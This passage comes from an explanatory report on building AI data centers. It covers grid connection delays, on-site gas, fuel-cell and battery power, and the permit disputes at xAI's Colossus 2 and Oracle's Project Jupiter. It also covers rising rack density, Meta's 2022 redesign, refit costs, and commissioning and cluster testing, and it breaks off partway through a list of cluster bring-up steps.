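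Meta's engineers list two earlier failures that would have been much worse for a tent. In March 2022, an explosion and fire at a substation disabled one set of switchgear for two days. In September 2023, overheated transformers disabled both sets at another data center, and repairs took three months. No servers lost power either time, because the conventional buildings had other power sources.

AI training can tolerate occasional interruptions, which is the usual defense of these facilities. If a job saves its progress every hour, a sudden failure destroys half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. But Meta says that one failure can halt a job running on thousands of GPUs, and that jobs that fail too often stop making progress. It worked with partners to cut its interruption rate by a factor of about 50.

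The defense also applies only to training. Meta's engineers warn that losing a tent could take down a region's other services, because Meta keeps only enough spare capacity to cover about a tenth of a tent. Losing a tent that hosts core services could also stop training in other buildings. The engineers recommend putting the most important services in more reliable buildings and using software that can move work elsewhere.

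Opening sooner can still make up for a lot of downtime. If a tent opens 12 months before a conventional building would, the building will have run for 48 months by the time the tent is five years old. The tent could therefore be out of action for 12 of its 60 months and still have done as much computing. An outage like the one in September 2023 would use up three of those 12 months. Waiting for a gas plant would also count as downtime, and for Buildings 22–27 that wait may be twice as long as the time saved.

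## Temporary power while waiting for the grid

Meta is building gas plants at Prometheus, presumably because enough grid power would take even longer to arrive. Generators on a site's own side of the utility's meter can provide bridge power, which is temporary electricity until the grid connection is ready, or they can run the site permanently. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports 75 GW of firm orders for such equipment for AI sites, but forecasts that only about 3 GW of IT power will run on it by the end of 2026.

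### Why a grid connection takes years

A developer first asks the utility for a set number of megawatts. The request joins a queue, and the utility, often with the regional grid operator, studies whether the network can carry the extra load. Requests used to be cheap, and Holbrook and colleagues describe people making a quick profit on sites after spending a few million dollars at most. Queues therefore contain many projects that nobody will build. When one drops out, the utility may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it.

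The studies are strict because the network has to keep working after any single line or large transformer fails. Suppose two lines that can each carry 300 MW feed an area that uses 250 MW. If one line fails, the other can still supply the whole area. A new 200 MW campus would raise the load to 450 MW, which is more than one line can carry, so the utility has to build a third line first, even though the existing two can carry 600 MW when both are working.

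The utility then needs a route, permits, agreements with landowners, and transformers, which also have long lead times. If the region is also short of generation, it may need a new power plant, which can easily take more than five years.

Regional figures are patchy, and each one counts something slightly different.

| Region | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US average | about 4 years | Electrical Contractor, citing JLL |
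| Northern Virginia | about 7 years for 100 MW | Electrical Contractor |
| Texas (Denton) | 2 to 5 years from the city's approval in November 2024 | The Real Deal |
| Texas (Helios) | 2.7 GW under study, not expected before 2029 | Epoch AI |
| Ohio (SoftBank's campus) | no date; PJM was still planning its study in October 2026 | Howland |

Texas may be slower than its two rows suggest. OODA Loop's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, which summarizes a December 2025 SemiAnalysis report, puts new requests there at tens of gigawatts a month and approvals at barely more than one gigawatt in a year.

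### What batteries can and can't do

Batteries can help a campus connect before the utility finishes its upgrades. In the example above, the utility could connect the 200 MW campus without a third line if the operator promised to draw only 50 MW whenever a line fails or demand peaks. To keep every computer running through a four-hour peak, the operator would need 150 MW of batteries holding 600 megawatt-hours, or about 150 units the size of shipping containers, each holding 4 megawatt-hours.

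In May 2026, Texas regulators approved a 760 MW data center next to a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. When the grid operator requests it, the data center has to cut its consumption or switch to backup power, and the plant has to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

Batteries also protect generators from swings in the computers' power use. According to SemiAnalysis, a training cluster's power use jumps during heavy calculations and dips while the chips exchange data. At Colossus 1 the load changed by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings.

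Batteries cannot replace the grid connection for months. Running 200 MW for half a year takes about 875,000 megawatt-hours, nearly 1,500 times what the batteries in the example hold, and something would still have to charge them. Batteries also make short circuits harder to detect on a site with no grid connection, because breakers identify a fault by its surge of current. During a fault, engines and turbines supply five to ten times their normal current, but batteries and fuel cells supply at most about twice theirs.

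### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

A campus that needs months of power therefore needs generators, nearly all of which run on natural gas. The table below compares the options. Its delivery times come from Bobby Noble for new turbines and Power Systems Design for engines. The delivery time for fuel cells is the best case that Nevokshonoff's *Cracks in the Pipe* attributes to the manufacturer, Bloom Energy. Fuel costs assume gas at $4 per thousand cubic feet.

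| Option | Delivery | Unit size | Gas per kWh | Nitrogen oxides per kWh | Fuel cost per kWh | Use after the grid arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-mounted turbines | 18 to 36 months new, a few months if rented or secondhand | about 15 to 35 MW | about 10 cubic feet | 0.36 g at Southaven (alleged) | 4.0¢ | Move to another site or sell |
| Gas engines | 18 to 24 months | 0.5 to 20 MW | 8.3 cubic feet | about 0.1 g with exhaust treatment | 3.3¢ | Backup |
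| Fuel cells | as little as 55 days | 65 kW, in large banks | 6.8 cubic feet | about 0.002 g | 2.7¢ | Often stay under long contracts |
| Batteries | typically under a year | about 4 MWh | none | none on site | cost of charging, plus losses | Peaks, backup and smoothing |

The gas figures for engines and fuel cells are rough because they come from dividing the size of a pipeline or gas contract by the generators it can feed. The turbine figure is a typical value.

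When bridge power is used for only a few years, fuel is the smaller part of its cost. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for 1 GW of IT power costs about $5 billion. If the whole site draws 1.2 GW around the clock, the plant adds about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour when the owner spreads its price over 15 years, and 16 cents over three years. Fuel brings the total to 6 to 7 cents over 15 years and 19 to 20 cents over three, before interest and maintenance. The owner's cost therefore depends on whether it can sell the generators later or rent them instead of buying. Companies such as VoltaGrid now sell the electricity instead of the machines, and truck in compressed gas until a pipeline is ready.

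An off-grid site also has to buy spares. The next table shows how many units would supply 200 MW with one spare for every four running, with counts rounded up.

| Unit | Running | Spare | Total | Installed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbine, 400 MW | 1 | 1 | 2 | 800 MW |
| Truck-mounted turbine, 30 MW | 7 | 2 | 9 | 270 MW |
| Truck-mounted turbine, 18 MW | 12 | 3 | 15 | 270 MW |
| Gas engine, 4.25 MW | 48 | 12 | 60 | 255 MW |
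| Gas engine, 0.5 MW | 400 | 100 | 500 | 250 MW |
| Fuel cell module, 65 kW | 3,077 | 770 | 3,847 | 250 MW |

Smaller units leave less capacity idle as spares, but there are more of them to install and maintain. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 1.4 GW of IT power and uses more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each. The method gives a similar number, 495, at 1.2 times the IT power.

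Waiting for an air permit can delay a plant as much as waiting for its equipment. US regulators look at a plant's potential to emit, which is the pollution it would produce running at full power all year. Most gas plants without a steam turbine face a full federal review if they could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. The review includes air-quality modeling and public comment, and can add years. At 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, 250 MW of engines could emit 241 tons a year, just under the limit. At the rate alleged in Southaven, the same capacity could emit about 860 tons. The limit is much lower in places with bad smog, such as Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons.

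### Memphis and Southaven

xAI brought gas generators to its first Memphis cluster on trucks, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*. Colossus 1 then followed the usual plan for bridge power, with the grid taking over and the generators moving into a backup role.

For Colossus 2, xAI put the data center in Memphis and the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on a former Duke Energy site that an affiliate bought in July 2025. This made Mississippi responsible for the air permit instead of Shelby County, Tennessee, which had permitted the turbines at Colossus 1. Mississippi's environment department treated the new turbines as mobile and temporary because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and let them run for up to 12 months without a permit.

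The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes a narrower view of such exemptions. Its January 2026 rule confirmed that federal emission standards cover any turbine that burns at least 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, enough to generate only about 1 MW of electricity. The federal exemption for portable equipment that stays in one place for less than 12 months therefore applies to piston engines but not to turbines of that size or larger.

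In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. By then xAI had been installing turbines for about seven months, roughly the head start it gained by not waiting for the permit.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and a subsidiary on April 14 over turbines at Colossus 2. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the complaint lists at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW. The turbines could emit an estimated 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the federal review limit, along with 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde. Residents are worried because nitrogen oxides and fine particles can harm breathing and formaldehyde can cause cancer.

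The site kept growing after the lawsuit. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that it had 59 turbines in July. The article also gives a newer estimate from the NAACP's lawyers that the turbines could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. This estimate is higher than the earlier one, probably because there are more turbines. Both estimates come from the plaintiffs, and no court has confirmed them.

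xAI argued that the turbines were mobile and so needed no permit, that the plaintiffs had no standing, and that the Clean Air Act's provision for citizen lawsuits was unconstitutional. In August it also said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year.

The federal government sided with the company in court, despite the EPA's rule. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. It argued that Colossus 2 supports national security operations. The court refused in October, and the department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

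On October 30 Judge Debra Brown rejected all three of xAI's arguments and found that the turbines aren't mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. The ruling only lets the case go ahead, but xAI has lost its main defense. She had yet to rule on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which could restrict the turbines before a trial. Other developers who copy xAI risk having a court cut off power to a running cluster.

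### Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene uses both grid power and its own gas plant. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the site would have 10 gas turbines totaling 361 MW, according to a reader's comment on Cleanview's newsletter. That is a little under a third of the campus's current facility power, which is probably about 1,150 MW.

The developer, Crusoe, applied for its own gas pipeline to the plant. Getting approval is fairly simple in Texas because a company mostly deals with one state agency, although it still needs federal permits to cross rivers and the agreement of landowners along the route.

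### Project Jupiter

The campus Oracle is developing for OpenAI near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, depends entirely on its own power generation. In November 2025 the developers applied to run it on gas turbines, split into two plants that would each emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. One plant could have emitted 521 tons, and its owner asked for an enforceable cap of 248.9 tons. The state's Environment Department found that it couldn't practically enforce limits so close to 250 tons, and the developers lowered both caps to 245 tons. They withdrew the applications after about 7,000 public comments.

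Oracle (2026) announced on April 27 that up to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells would replace the turbines and diesel generators and cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit very little nitrogen oxide. They still emit carbon dioxide and need an air permit and a gas supply.

The gas was supposed to come through the 17.77-mile Green Chile pipeline, which crosses state land. New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the route in March and again in July. She wrote that it would bring "no significant benefits for state lands" (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). The pipeline company moved the opening from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027. Holbrook and colleagues think April or May is more likely, with enough gas for the whole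 plant only in mid-2028.

In September Oracle sent the developer, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl, its force majeure notice. A person familiar with the deal blames delays in securing power and expects the program to slip by a year, according to Reuters' *Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say*. The Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that the notice could let Oracle postpone rent for three years. Oracle says such notices are common and don't prove that a project is late, and Blue Owl says its financial commitments haven't changed.

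Oracle has considered trucking in the gas, as it has done for more than a year at a site near Salt Lake City. Trucked gas costs about four times as much as pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). The number of trucks is probably a bigger problem than the cost. Trucks could deliver enough gas to start the first building but not to run the campus, because 1,600 MW of fuel cells would need about 260 million cubic feet a day, or 650 truckloads if each trailer holds 400,000 cubic feet.

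The air permit is late too. New Mexico's Supreme Court paused the process in August and let it resume in September, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that state staff then noticed new modeling had doubled some pollution estimates. Critics also object that Bloom based its projections on a test of one 65-kilowatt cell and multiplied the result by 37,800.

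In October the developers offered to use only 1,600 of the plant's 2,462 MW. They said this would cut emissions by about 35%, the same as the share of capacity they promised not to use. The unused 862 MW is more than half the running capacity, proportionally about twice the spare capacity in the 200 MW example. Opponents have questioned why Oracle needs so much capacity.

In early November the developers and the state asked to cancel the December permit hearing, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). Ashraf reported in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* that the developers also gave up their right to a decision by November 23 to avoid a possible refusal. The decision will probably fall to the administration of Governor-elect Deb Haaland, who plans to pause large data center projects on her first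 day in office.

Buildings already stand on the site without power. Bloom's 55-day delivery time can't get them power sooner, because the schedule depends on the pipeline and the permit. Bloom also may not be able to deliver an order this large that quickly, as it had only about 1.5 GW of fuel cells running worldwide in January, according to AskTraders' *Bloom Energy Stock Surged on Monday; Here's Why*.

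### Whether data centers will return to utilities

Mitsubishi's Eisaku Ito expects the cost of off-grid power to push data centers back to utilities, Penrod reported in November 2026. The arithmetic above partly supports him, since an off-grid owner pays for spares and may have only a few years to recover the cost of the plant. But Ito has a commercial interest in this outcome, because power companies buy nearly all of Mitsubishi's turbines.

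The case against Ito is that the grid can't deliver the power soon enough at any price. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast that on-site plants will supply more than half of the data center capacity added each year by 2028. AI companies can also afford expensive electricity. If on-site power costs 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour than grid power, a campus with 1 GW of IT power pays roughly $1 billion more a year. Cleanview estimates that such a campus can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year, while Holbrook and colleagues put sales of AI services at $100 billion. Even on the lower estimate, opening a year earlier is worth far more than the extra cost of power.

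Ito is probably right that many data centers will return to utilities, but reliability seems a better reason than cost. Holbrook and colleagues report that some developers of off-grid projects plan to have power 99% to 99.9% of the time, which allows between 9 and 88 hours of outages a year. Those developers expect a grid connection to cut the outages by about 90%. Bridge power lets a developer open first and connect later instead of waiting four years for the grid.

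## Rising rack density and Meta's 2022 redesign

A developer who has found power for a campus still has to design the building for computers that may not exist yet. Rack density, the power that one rack draws, has risen almost sixfold in about four years, and NVIDIA has announced a rack that would more than double it.

The table starts with Epoch AI's figure for ordinary racks. The Hopper and Blackwell figures, for two generations of NVIDIA chips, come from *Только одна стойка ускорителей Nvidia Kyber Ultra NVL576 будет потреблять 600 кВт* (2026). NVIDIA uses 227 kW as the maximum when planning for its current Vera Rubin racks. The figure for the next rack, Kyber, comes from *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*, on the trade site Data Center Dynamics. The last two columns are calculations that assume the air warms by 10°C as it passes through the rack and the rack distributes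 power at 50 volts, roughly the usual level.

| Rack | Year | Power | Air needed (cubic meters a second) | Current (amperes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | – | about 10 kW | 0.8 | 200 |
| Hopper | 2022 | 40 kW | 3.3 | 800 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 120 kW | 10 | 2,400 |
| Vera Rubin | 2026 | up to 227 kW | 19 | 4,500 |
| Kyber | announced for late 2027 | 600 kW | 50 | 12,000 |

Kyber has 144 GPUs with four computing dies each. Some articles report 576 GPUs because they count each die as a GPU, as heise online's *Kyber Rack* explains.

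### What breaks as racks get denser

As rack density rises, air cooling is the first thing to fail. Pushing 50 cubic meters of air a second through the front of a rack 0.6 meters wide and 2.2 meters tall would require air moving at about 38 meters a second, which is hurricane speed. Shrivastava's *What is Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI computing system* describes Vera Rubin as NVIDIA's first fully liquid-cooled system, so a hall without liquid cooling can't run it.

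Denser racks also need more copper. A busbar is the metal bar that carries current to the computers in a rack. If each square millimeter of copper carries 2 amperes, a 12,000-ampere busbar needs a cross-section of 60 square centimeters, about as thick as a fence post, and a second bar has to carry the current back. The cables that feed the rack must be larger too, because on a typical 415-volt supply an ordinary rack draws about 14 amperes and Kyber would draw about 835.

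Rack weight matters mostly in older or multistory buildings. A Vera Rubin rack weighs close to two metric tons and stands on about half a square meter, so the floor directly under it carries about four tons per square meter. Engineers typically design office floors for about a quarter of a ton per square meter.

Chipmakers accept the difficulties of dense racks because copper links between GPUs work only over a few meters at the speeds AI needs. NVIDIA therefore packs 72 GPUs around one copper spine. An old hall with 1,000 rack positions at 10 kW each can power only 44 Vera Rubin racks. Unless the operator rewires the hall, those racks end up far apart, connected by long runs of optical fiber.

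### Two years to build, one year per chip

Epoch AI estimates that a large campus takes around two years to build. New chips now come out about once a year, so a developer who fixes the design at groundbreaking will open the campus about two chip generations later. A Meta executive compared new supercomputers to the phones and televisions that come out every holiday season, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. Alan Duong, Meta's head of data center engineering, expects the company's buildings to last 20 to 30 years or more. If the chips last five years, a building that stands for 25 years will house five sets of them.

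Specifications can also change late. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports that NVIDIA raised the Rubin chip's power by 500 watts, to 2,300 watts. Across 72 GPUs, that adds 36 kW per rack, nearly as much as an entire Hopper rack draws.

Building for very dense racks is also risky because they may arrive late. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA's Kyber rack had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028, according to *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (The News International, 2026). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to the midplane, a circuit board that joins the rack's other boards, and reports that NVIDIA dropped a stopgap version after customers objected. NVIDIA denied the delay, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu,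 2026).

A developer who believed the original date might build a 100 MW hall with 167 positions for Kyber racks. If the developer had to fill those positions with Vera Rubin racks instead, they would draw only 38 MW, leaving more than half of the hall's power unused.

NVIDIA reduces the problem by keeping the rack's frame similar from one generation to the next. But a Vera Rubin rack needs almost twice the power and cooling of a Blackwell rack, so NVIDIA's claim that it offers "a seamless transition from prior generations" may be true of the frame but not of the power and cooling.

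### Meta's pause

Meta changed its data center plans during construction. Its older data centers were H-shaped, and it usually put five or more identical ones on a site. Each building had a power capacity in the low tens of megawatts and no liquid cooling.

Meta planned to start building an $800 million data center of about 900,000 square feet in Temple, Texas, in spring 2022, according to the City of Temple's *Meta to build new Hyperscale Data Center in Temple*. At the time, Meta ran most of its AI on ordinary processors. During 2022 it scrapped the rollout of its own AI chip and ordered billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA GPUs instead, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Cyprus Mail. In a memo dated September 20, 2022, Santosh Janardhan, Meta's new head of infrastructure, called for a fundamental shift in the design of its facilities, which needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32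 times the networking capacity.

In December 2022 Meta cancelled an expansion in Odense, Denmark, and paused work in Temple, Texas, and on part of its site in Huntsville, Alabama. DCD's *Meta pauses construction of Temple, Texas data center* reports that Meta said it was changing the design and that the pause would be temporary. The replacement design wasn't final, according to DCD's *Meta's Huntsville, Alabama data center expansion next to be stopped*. Bisnow's *Meta Stops Construction On 2 U.S. Data Centers* reports that 11 projects were due for a redesign. Reuters counted four locations where Meta paused or cancelled work. Both numbers may be right, since Meta could redesign a project without stopping construction.

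Based on satellite evidence, Epoch AI reports that a partly built H-shaped data center stood at Temple on February 5, 2023, and dates its demolition to April 1. Meta publicly mentioned a pause and a new design, but not a demolition. However, Meta took a charge for abandoning data center assets, and a state filing lists the later project as new construction, both of which are consistent with Epoch AI's account.

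Meta (2023) reported that charge as $1.34 billion for the last quarter of 2022 and attributed it to the new design and the cancellation of multiple projects. The company reversed $224 million of it during 2023 (Meta, 2024), leaving a net cost of about $1.12 billion. Neither document gives Temple's share.

### The new design and its claims

Meta presented its new design in May 2023. Duong said that a data center started that day without planning for the future might be obsolete by the time it was finished, according to DCD's *Meta details AI data center redesign that led to facilities being scrapped*.

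The new halls cool ordinary servers with air and GPUs with liquid. Meta planned to start with a small share of liquid cooling and add more as needed. Meta removed the low-voltage switchgear, so power runs straight from the transformer to the rows of racks. This leaves less equipment to buy and makes it easier to raise rack density later. Meta also planned to install fewer diesel generators and rely more on software to handle failures.

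Meta claimed that the design would cost 31% less and halve the time needed to build a "complete full region", meaning a whole site rather than one building. Construction at Temple resumed in 2023, and the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Project Pasca* (2022) gives September 5 as the start date. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings were running by December 9, 2025, 27 months after that date.

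That isn't half of the two to three years that Cleanview gives for Meta's first five buildings at Prometheus. But Temple's two new buildings have a total of 152 MW of IT power, about as much as five older buildings with 30 MW each, so the claim could be true per megawatt.

The cost claim is harder to check. The state filing lists the project at $880 million for about 702,000 square feet, roughly 40% more per square foot than the original plan. But a denser building should cost more per square foot, and the two budgets may not cover the same things.

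Duong thought that Meta might still open its new capacity around the time it had originally planned, but at Temple it probably didn't. If the H-shaped building had taken two to three years from land clearing in April 2022, it would have opened between April 2024 and April 2025, which would mean the redesign delayed the opening by roughly 8 to 20 months. The data center in Kuna, Idaho, which DCD's *Meta resumes construction of Texas and Idaho data centers* also names as a first user of the design, opened in June 2026.

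Part of the design already looks dated. DCD's *How Meta redesigned its data centers for the AI era* reports that Duong was considering a maximum of 400 to 500 kW for a whole row of racks and hoped to avoid major upgrades for at least 15 years. Two Vera Rubin racks use 454 kW, and a single Kyber rack would exceed the limit. Duong had also expected the power of each AI chip to grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 over four years. Rubin draws 2,300 watts, more than three times the 700-watt maximum of the H100, which was the leading chip three years earlier, in 2023. Meta may have raised the row limit since that interview.

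### Obsolete, refitted or reassigned

Meta still used its old buildings for AI. In late 2023 it filled two of them with 24,000 H100s each, and it later emptied five for its cluster of 129,000. It also fit Blackwell chips into old buildings by placing four cooling racks beside every two Blackwell racks. The cooling racks use liquid to cool the chips but release the heat into the room's air, like a system that Meta (2022) had presented two months before the company paused construction. They bring the average down to about 23 kW per rack position, which an older hall can handle.

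Older data centers can also run less demanding workloads. Duong said that about 95% of Meta's infrastructure supported ordinary computing in 2023, and that the company had no plans to scrap even its first data centers, then more than a decade old.

The half-built data center at Temple would therefore probably have been useful, and Meta was short of computing capacity when it tore the building down. The best argument for the demolition is that the new buildings hold much more computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the first two opened with the equivalent of 173,000 H100s, about 86,000 each, compared with 24,000 H100s for an older building, though newer chips account for part of that gap. The site now has three buildings and 178 MW, and Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $6.7 billion, six times Meta's net write-off for all its abandoned projects. The delay probably mattered more than the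 loss of the half-built structure.

### What a refit costs

An operator can refit a hall for 600 kW racks by stripping it and keeping the land, the shell and the grid connection, though the refit would replace most of what made the building expensive. The Russian article therefore overstates the difficulty when it calls such refits "practically impossible" and says operators will have to build new sites.

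Turner & Townsend's cost shares and its Dallas benchmark of $10.51 per watt give a rough price for 20 MW of capacity:

| Work | Share of a new building's cost | Cost for 20 MW |
|---|---|---|
| New cooling only | 22% to 33% | $46 million to $69 million |
| New cooling and electrical systems | 70% to 87% | $147 million to $183 million |

These shares come from new construction, so they don't include the cost of removing old equipment. Like a factory conversion, a refit still needs 8 to 13.5 months of fit-out and testing. Meta probably converted its five buildings faster because it could still cool the H100s with air and didn't have to replace the cooling system. The operator also loses the use of the building during the work and has to move its servers elsewhere.

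### Building for unknown chips

Developers have several ways to leave room for chips they can't yet specify.

| Approach | What the developer can decide later | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Air and liquid cooling in one hall | The mix of GPUs and ordinary servers | Slower, with two systems to install and test |
| Finished shell, unfinished halls | Rack power, cooling and layout | The halls open later, but sooner than a new building would |
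| Full power and cooling, some racks left out | The number of racks | A slower start, then quick expansion |
| Short-lived structures such as tents | The next building | Faster, with lower reliability |
| 800-volt supply | Rack power, up to very high levels | Depends on new equipment arriving on time |

Meta chose the first approach. Duong acknowledged that it took extra capital and that planning for both air and water "doesn't do us any favors" in efficiency, cost or speed of deployment.

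Leaving halls unfinished lets the developer wait longest before choosing the power and cooling design. In the 22-month schedule, a developer who designs these systems only when the roof is on decides 13.5 months before opening instead of 22, which shortens the forecast by most of a chip generation. But switchgear and chillers can take most of a year to arrive, so the developer has to order standard equipment early and can leave only the final parts undecided, such as the coolant units and the power lines above the racks. Using modules loses much of this advantage, because delivery takes 12 months and fit-out and testing take 8, so the developer has to decide 20 months before opening.

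NVIDIA recommends building the space, power, cooling and network for the full design and then installing only the racks needed on the first day. It also advises sizing the power and cooling at each rack for its maximum, even though the site can't supply every rack's maximum at once. For example, NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100 MW site. That is about 556 racks, which would draw 126 MW at full power, so software has to limit their power. The developer therefore pays for at least a quarter more equipment near the racks than the site can use at any moment.

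Raising the voltage to 800 volts deals with the copper problem directly, because a Kyber rack then needs 750 amperes instead of 12,000 and the loss in the same bar falls by a factor of 256. *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (TechNews, 2026) reports that NVIDIA planned to have 800-volt power racks in stock by the third quarter of 2026 as an option for Vera Rubin customers, and that the research firm TrendForce expects wider use with Rubin Ultra, the generation meant for Kyber. A developer who wires a whole building for 800 volts now depends on a new supply chain and on racks that may not arrive until 2028. Adding separate power racks to a hall with ordinary wiring is probably safer, although they take up floor space.

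## Testing the building and the cluster before use

Finished data halls go through two rounds of testing before they can be used for computing. Commissioning tests the power and cooling systems, mostly before the computers arrive. Cluster bring-up tests the computers and the network between them, and includes burn-in. Time lost in the last of these tests normally delays the opening.

### The five commissioning levels

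Engineers usually number the stages of commissioning L1 to L5. *Commissioning & Performance Validation*, a guide from ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, describes how testing moves from single machines in the factory to the whole site. FMJ's *Beyond Traditional*, by the commissioning executive Travis Short, adds level 0 for design reviews and level 6 for handover.

The table follows one battery system and its switchgear through the levels at an unnamed 12 MW expansion, a case study in *Master Data Center Commissioning* (Mojzesz, 2026).

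| Level | What engineers test | Fault found | Project week |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Each large machine, at the factory | A battery alarm didn't work | 10 |
| L2 | Delivery and installation, such as damage and tightness of bolts | Two tightness readings were missing | 18 to 24 |
| L3 | Each machine on its own, after it has power | A breaker showed as closed when it was open | 27 |
| L4 | Each complete system, under load | None reported | 31 |
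| L5 | The whole facility, including a power failure | A breaker had the wrong label in the drawings | 34 |

The battery system took 24 weeks from its factory test to L5, but much of that was shipping, installation and waiting. Mojzesz puts total commissioning time at 10 to 14 weeks for a project above $60 million, compared with 4 to 6 weeks for an ordinary building. At Turner & Townsend's Dallas benchmark, $60 million buys only about 6 MW. SemiAnalysis's schedule for a 50 MW building allows about 19 weeks for commissioning. Larger buildings don't need proportionally more time, because crews can test several halls at once if they have enough specialists.

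L1 adds little to the schedule because it happens while crews are still building. L3 to L5 can't start until the site has electricity.

### Load banks and the deliberate power cut

A load bank is a large electric heater that takes the place of the computers during testing. It draws as much power and gives off as much heat as they would, so it tests the electrical and cooling systems together. In a liquid-cooled hall, it has to heat the coolant instead of the air, and Aggreko, which supplies temporary power equipment, offers liquid-to-liquid units for this. A full test of a 100 MW building requires 50 load banks of 2 MW each and 100 MW of electricity.

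Load testing finds faults that don't appear when a system is idle. At a 12 MW site that Short describes, the cooling tower fans kept overcorrecting under load. Engineers retuned the controls, and the cooling plant then used about 9% less electricity for the same cooling.

In the L5 test, engineers cut the utility power. The batteries have to carry the load while the generators start, synchronize and take over, and the pumps and chillers have to recover before the halls overheat. Nobody is supposed to intervene. The engineers repeat the test at several load levels and with other failures, such as a broken cooling tower.

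Power and cooling need to be tested together because a dense rack heats up quickly when cooling stops. Suppose the coolant loop holds 200 liters of water for each 227-kilowatt Vera Rubin rack. If the outdoor plant stops removing heat while the computers keep running, the water warms by 10°C in about 37 seconds. A cooling system that takes two minutes to restart could pass every test when tested alone and still fail when the power goes out.

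The test has to change for AI campuses that have no backup power for the GPUs. It should presumably show that the network core and its cooling survive an outage, and that thousands of racks can shut down and restart safely. Tests with ordinary load banks also can't show how the site will cope with the rapid power swings of a training run, because load banks draw steady power. The operator may first see those swings when the real computers start.

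### What goes wrong when testing is rushed

According to ASHRAE, builders now often start construction with incomplete designs, and the resulting delays leave less time for commissioning because the delivery date stays fixed. Faults cost more the later they are found. In Mojzesz's example of a 6 MW building, a dead heater on a generator costs $2,300 to fix, but finding it during L4 means repeating a test day for $27,800. A control fault at L5 costs $9,700 to fix, plus $96,400 and five days for the retest. The figures are illustrative, and Mojzesz's company sells software for keeping test records. However, most of the extra cost in the example is for rented equipment and specialists who have to come back, which is plausible.

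Liquid cooling makes shortcuts riskier. Crews have to flush the pipes before connecting any computers, because dirt left over from construction can clog the metal plates that cool the chips. ASHRAE warns that clogged plates can cause long delays, so saving a few days on flushing could easily set the project back by weeks.

Rushed projects also tend to skip operator training. L4 and L5 testing is the operators' best chance to practice responding to failures before customers depend on the site.

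Evidence on how often this happens is thin. Simon Baker, an engineer at the construction software company Procore, says commissioning delays add 4 to 6 weeks on average. Octave's *Why data center operations may face forced downtime after completion?* cites a 2025 Uptime Institute survey in which 80% of respondents said better processes could have prevented their latest outage. But that figure covers daily operations as well as commissioning, and both Procore and Octave sell products meant to help.

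### Bringing up the cluster

The computers need their own tests. The AI company Imbue published one of the most detailed accounts, about a 2024 cluster of 4,088 H100s in 511 machines. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes an air-cooled generation of servers, so the leak checks in the list below come from newer systems. The usual order is roughly this:

1. Leak checks. Technicians fill and pressurize the coolant pipes before the racks get power. CoreWeave (2026), a cloud company, built a valve assembly for each Vera Rubin rack that watches for leaks and can shut off one rack without disturbing its neighbors.
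2. Power-on. About 10% of Imbue's machines failed to boot, which is roughly 50. The causes included unplugged cables, broken power supplies and missing GPUs.
3. Firmware. Technicians install the same versions of the low-level software on every part. NVIDIA's installation guide for GB200 and GB300 racks, its two Blackwell rack systems, puts this right after power-on and before the software that schedules jobs.
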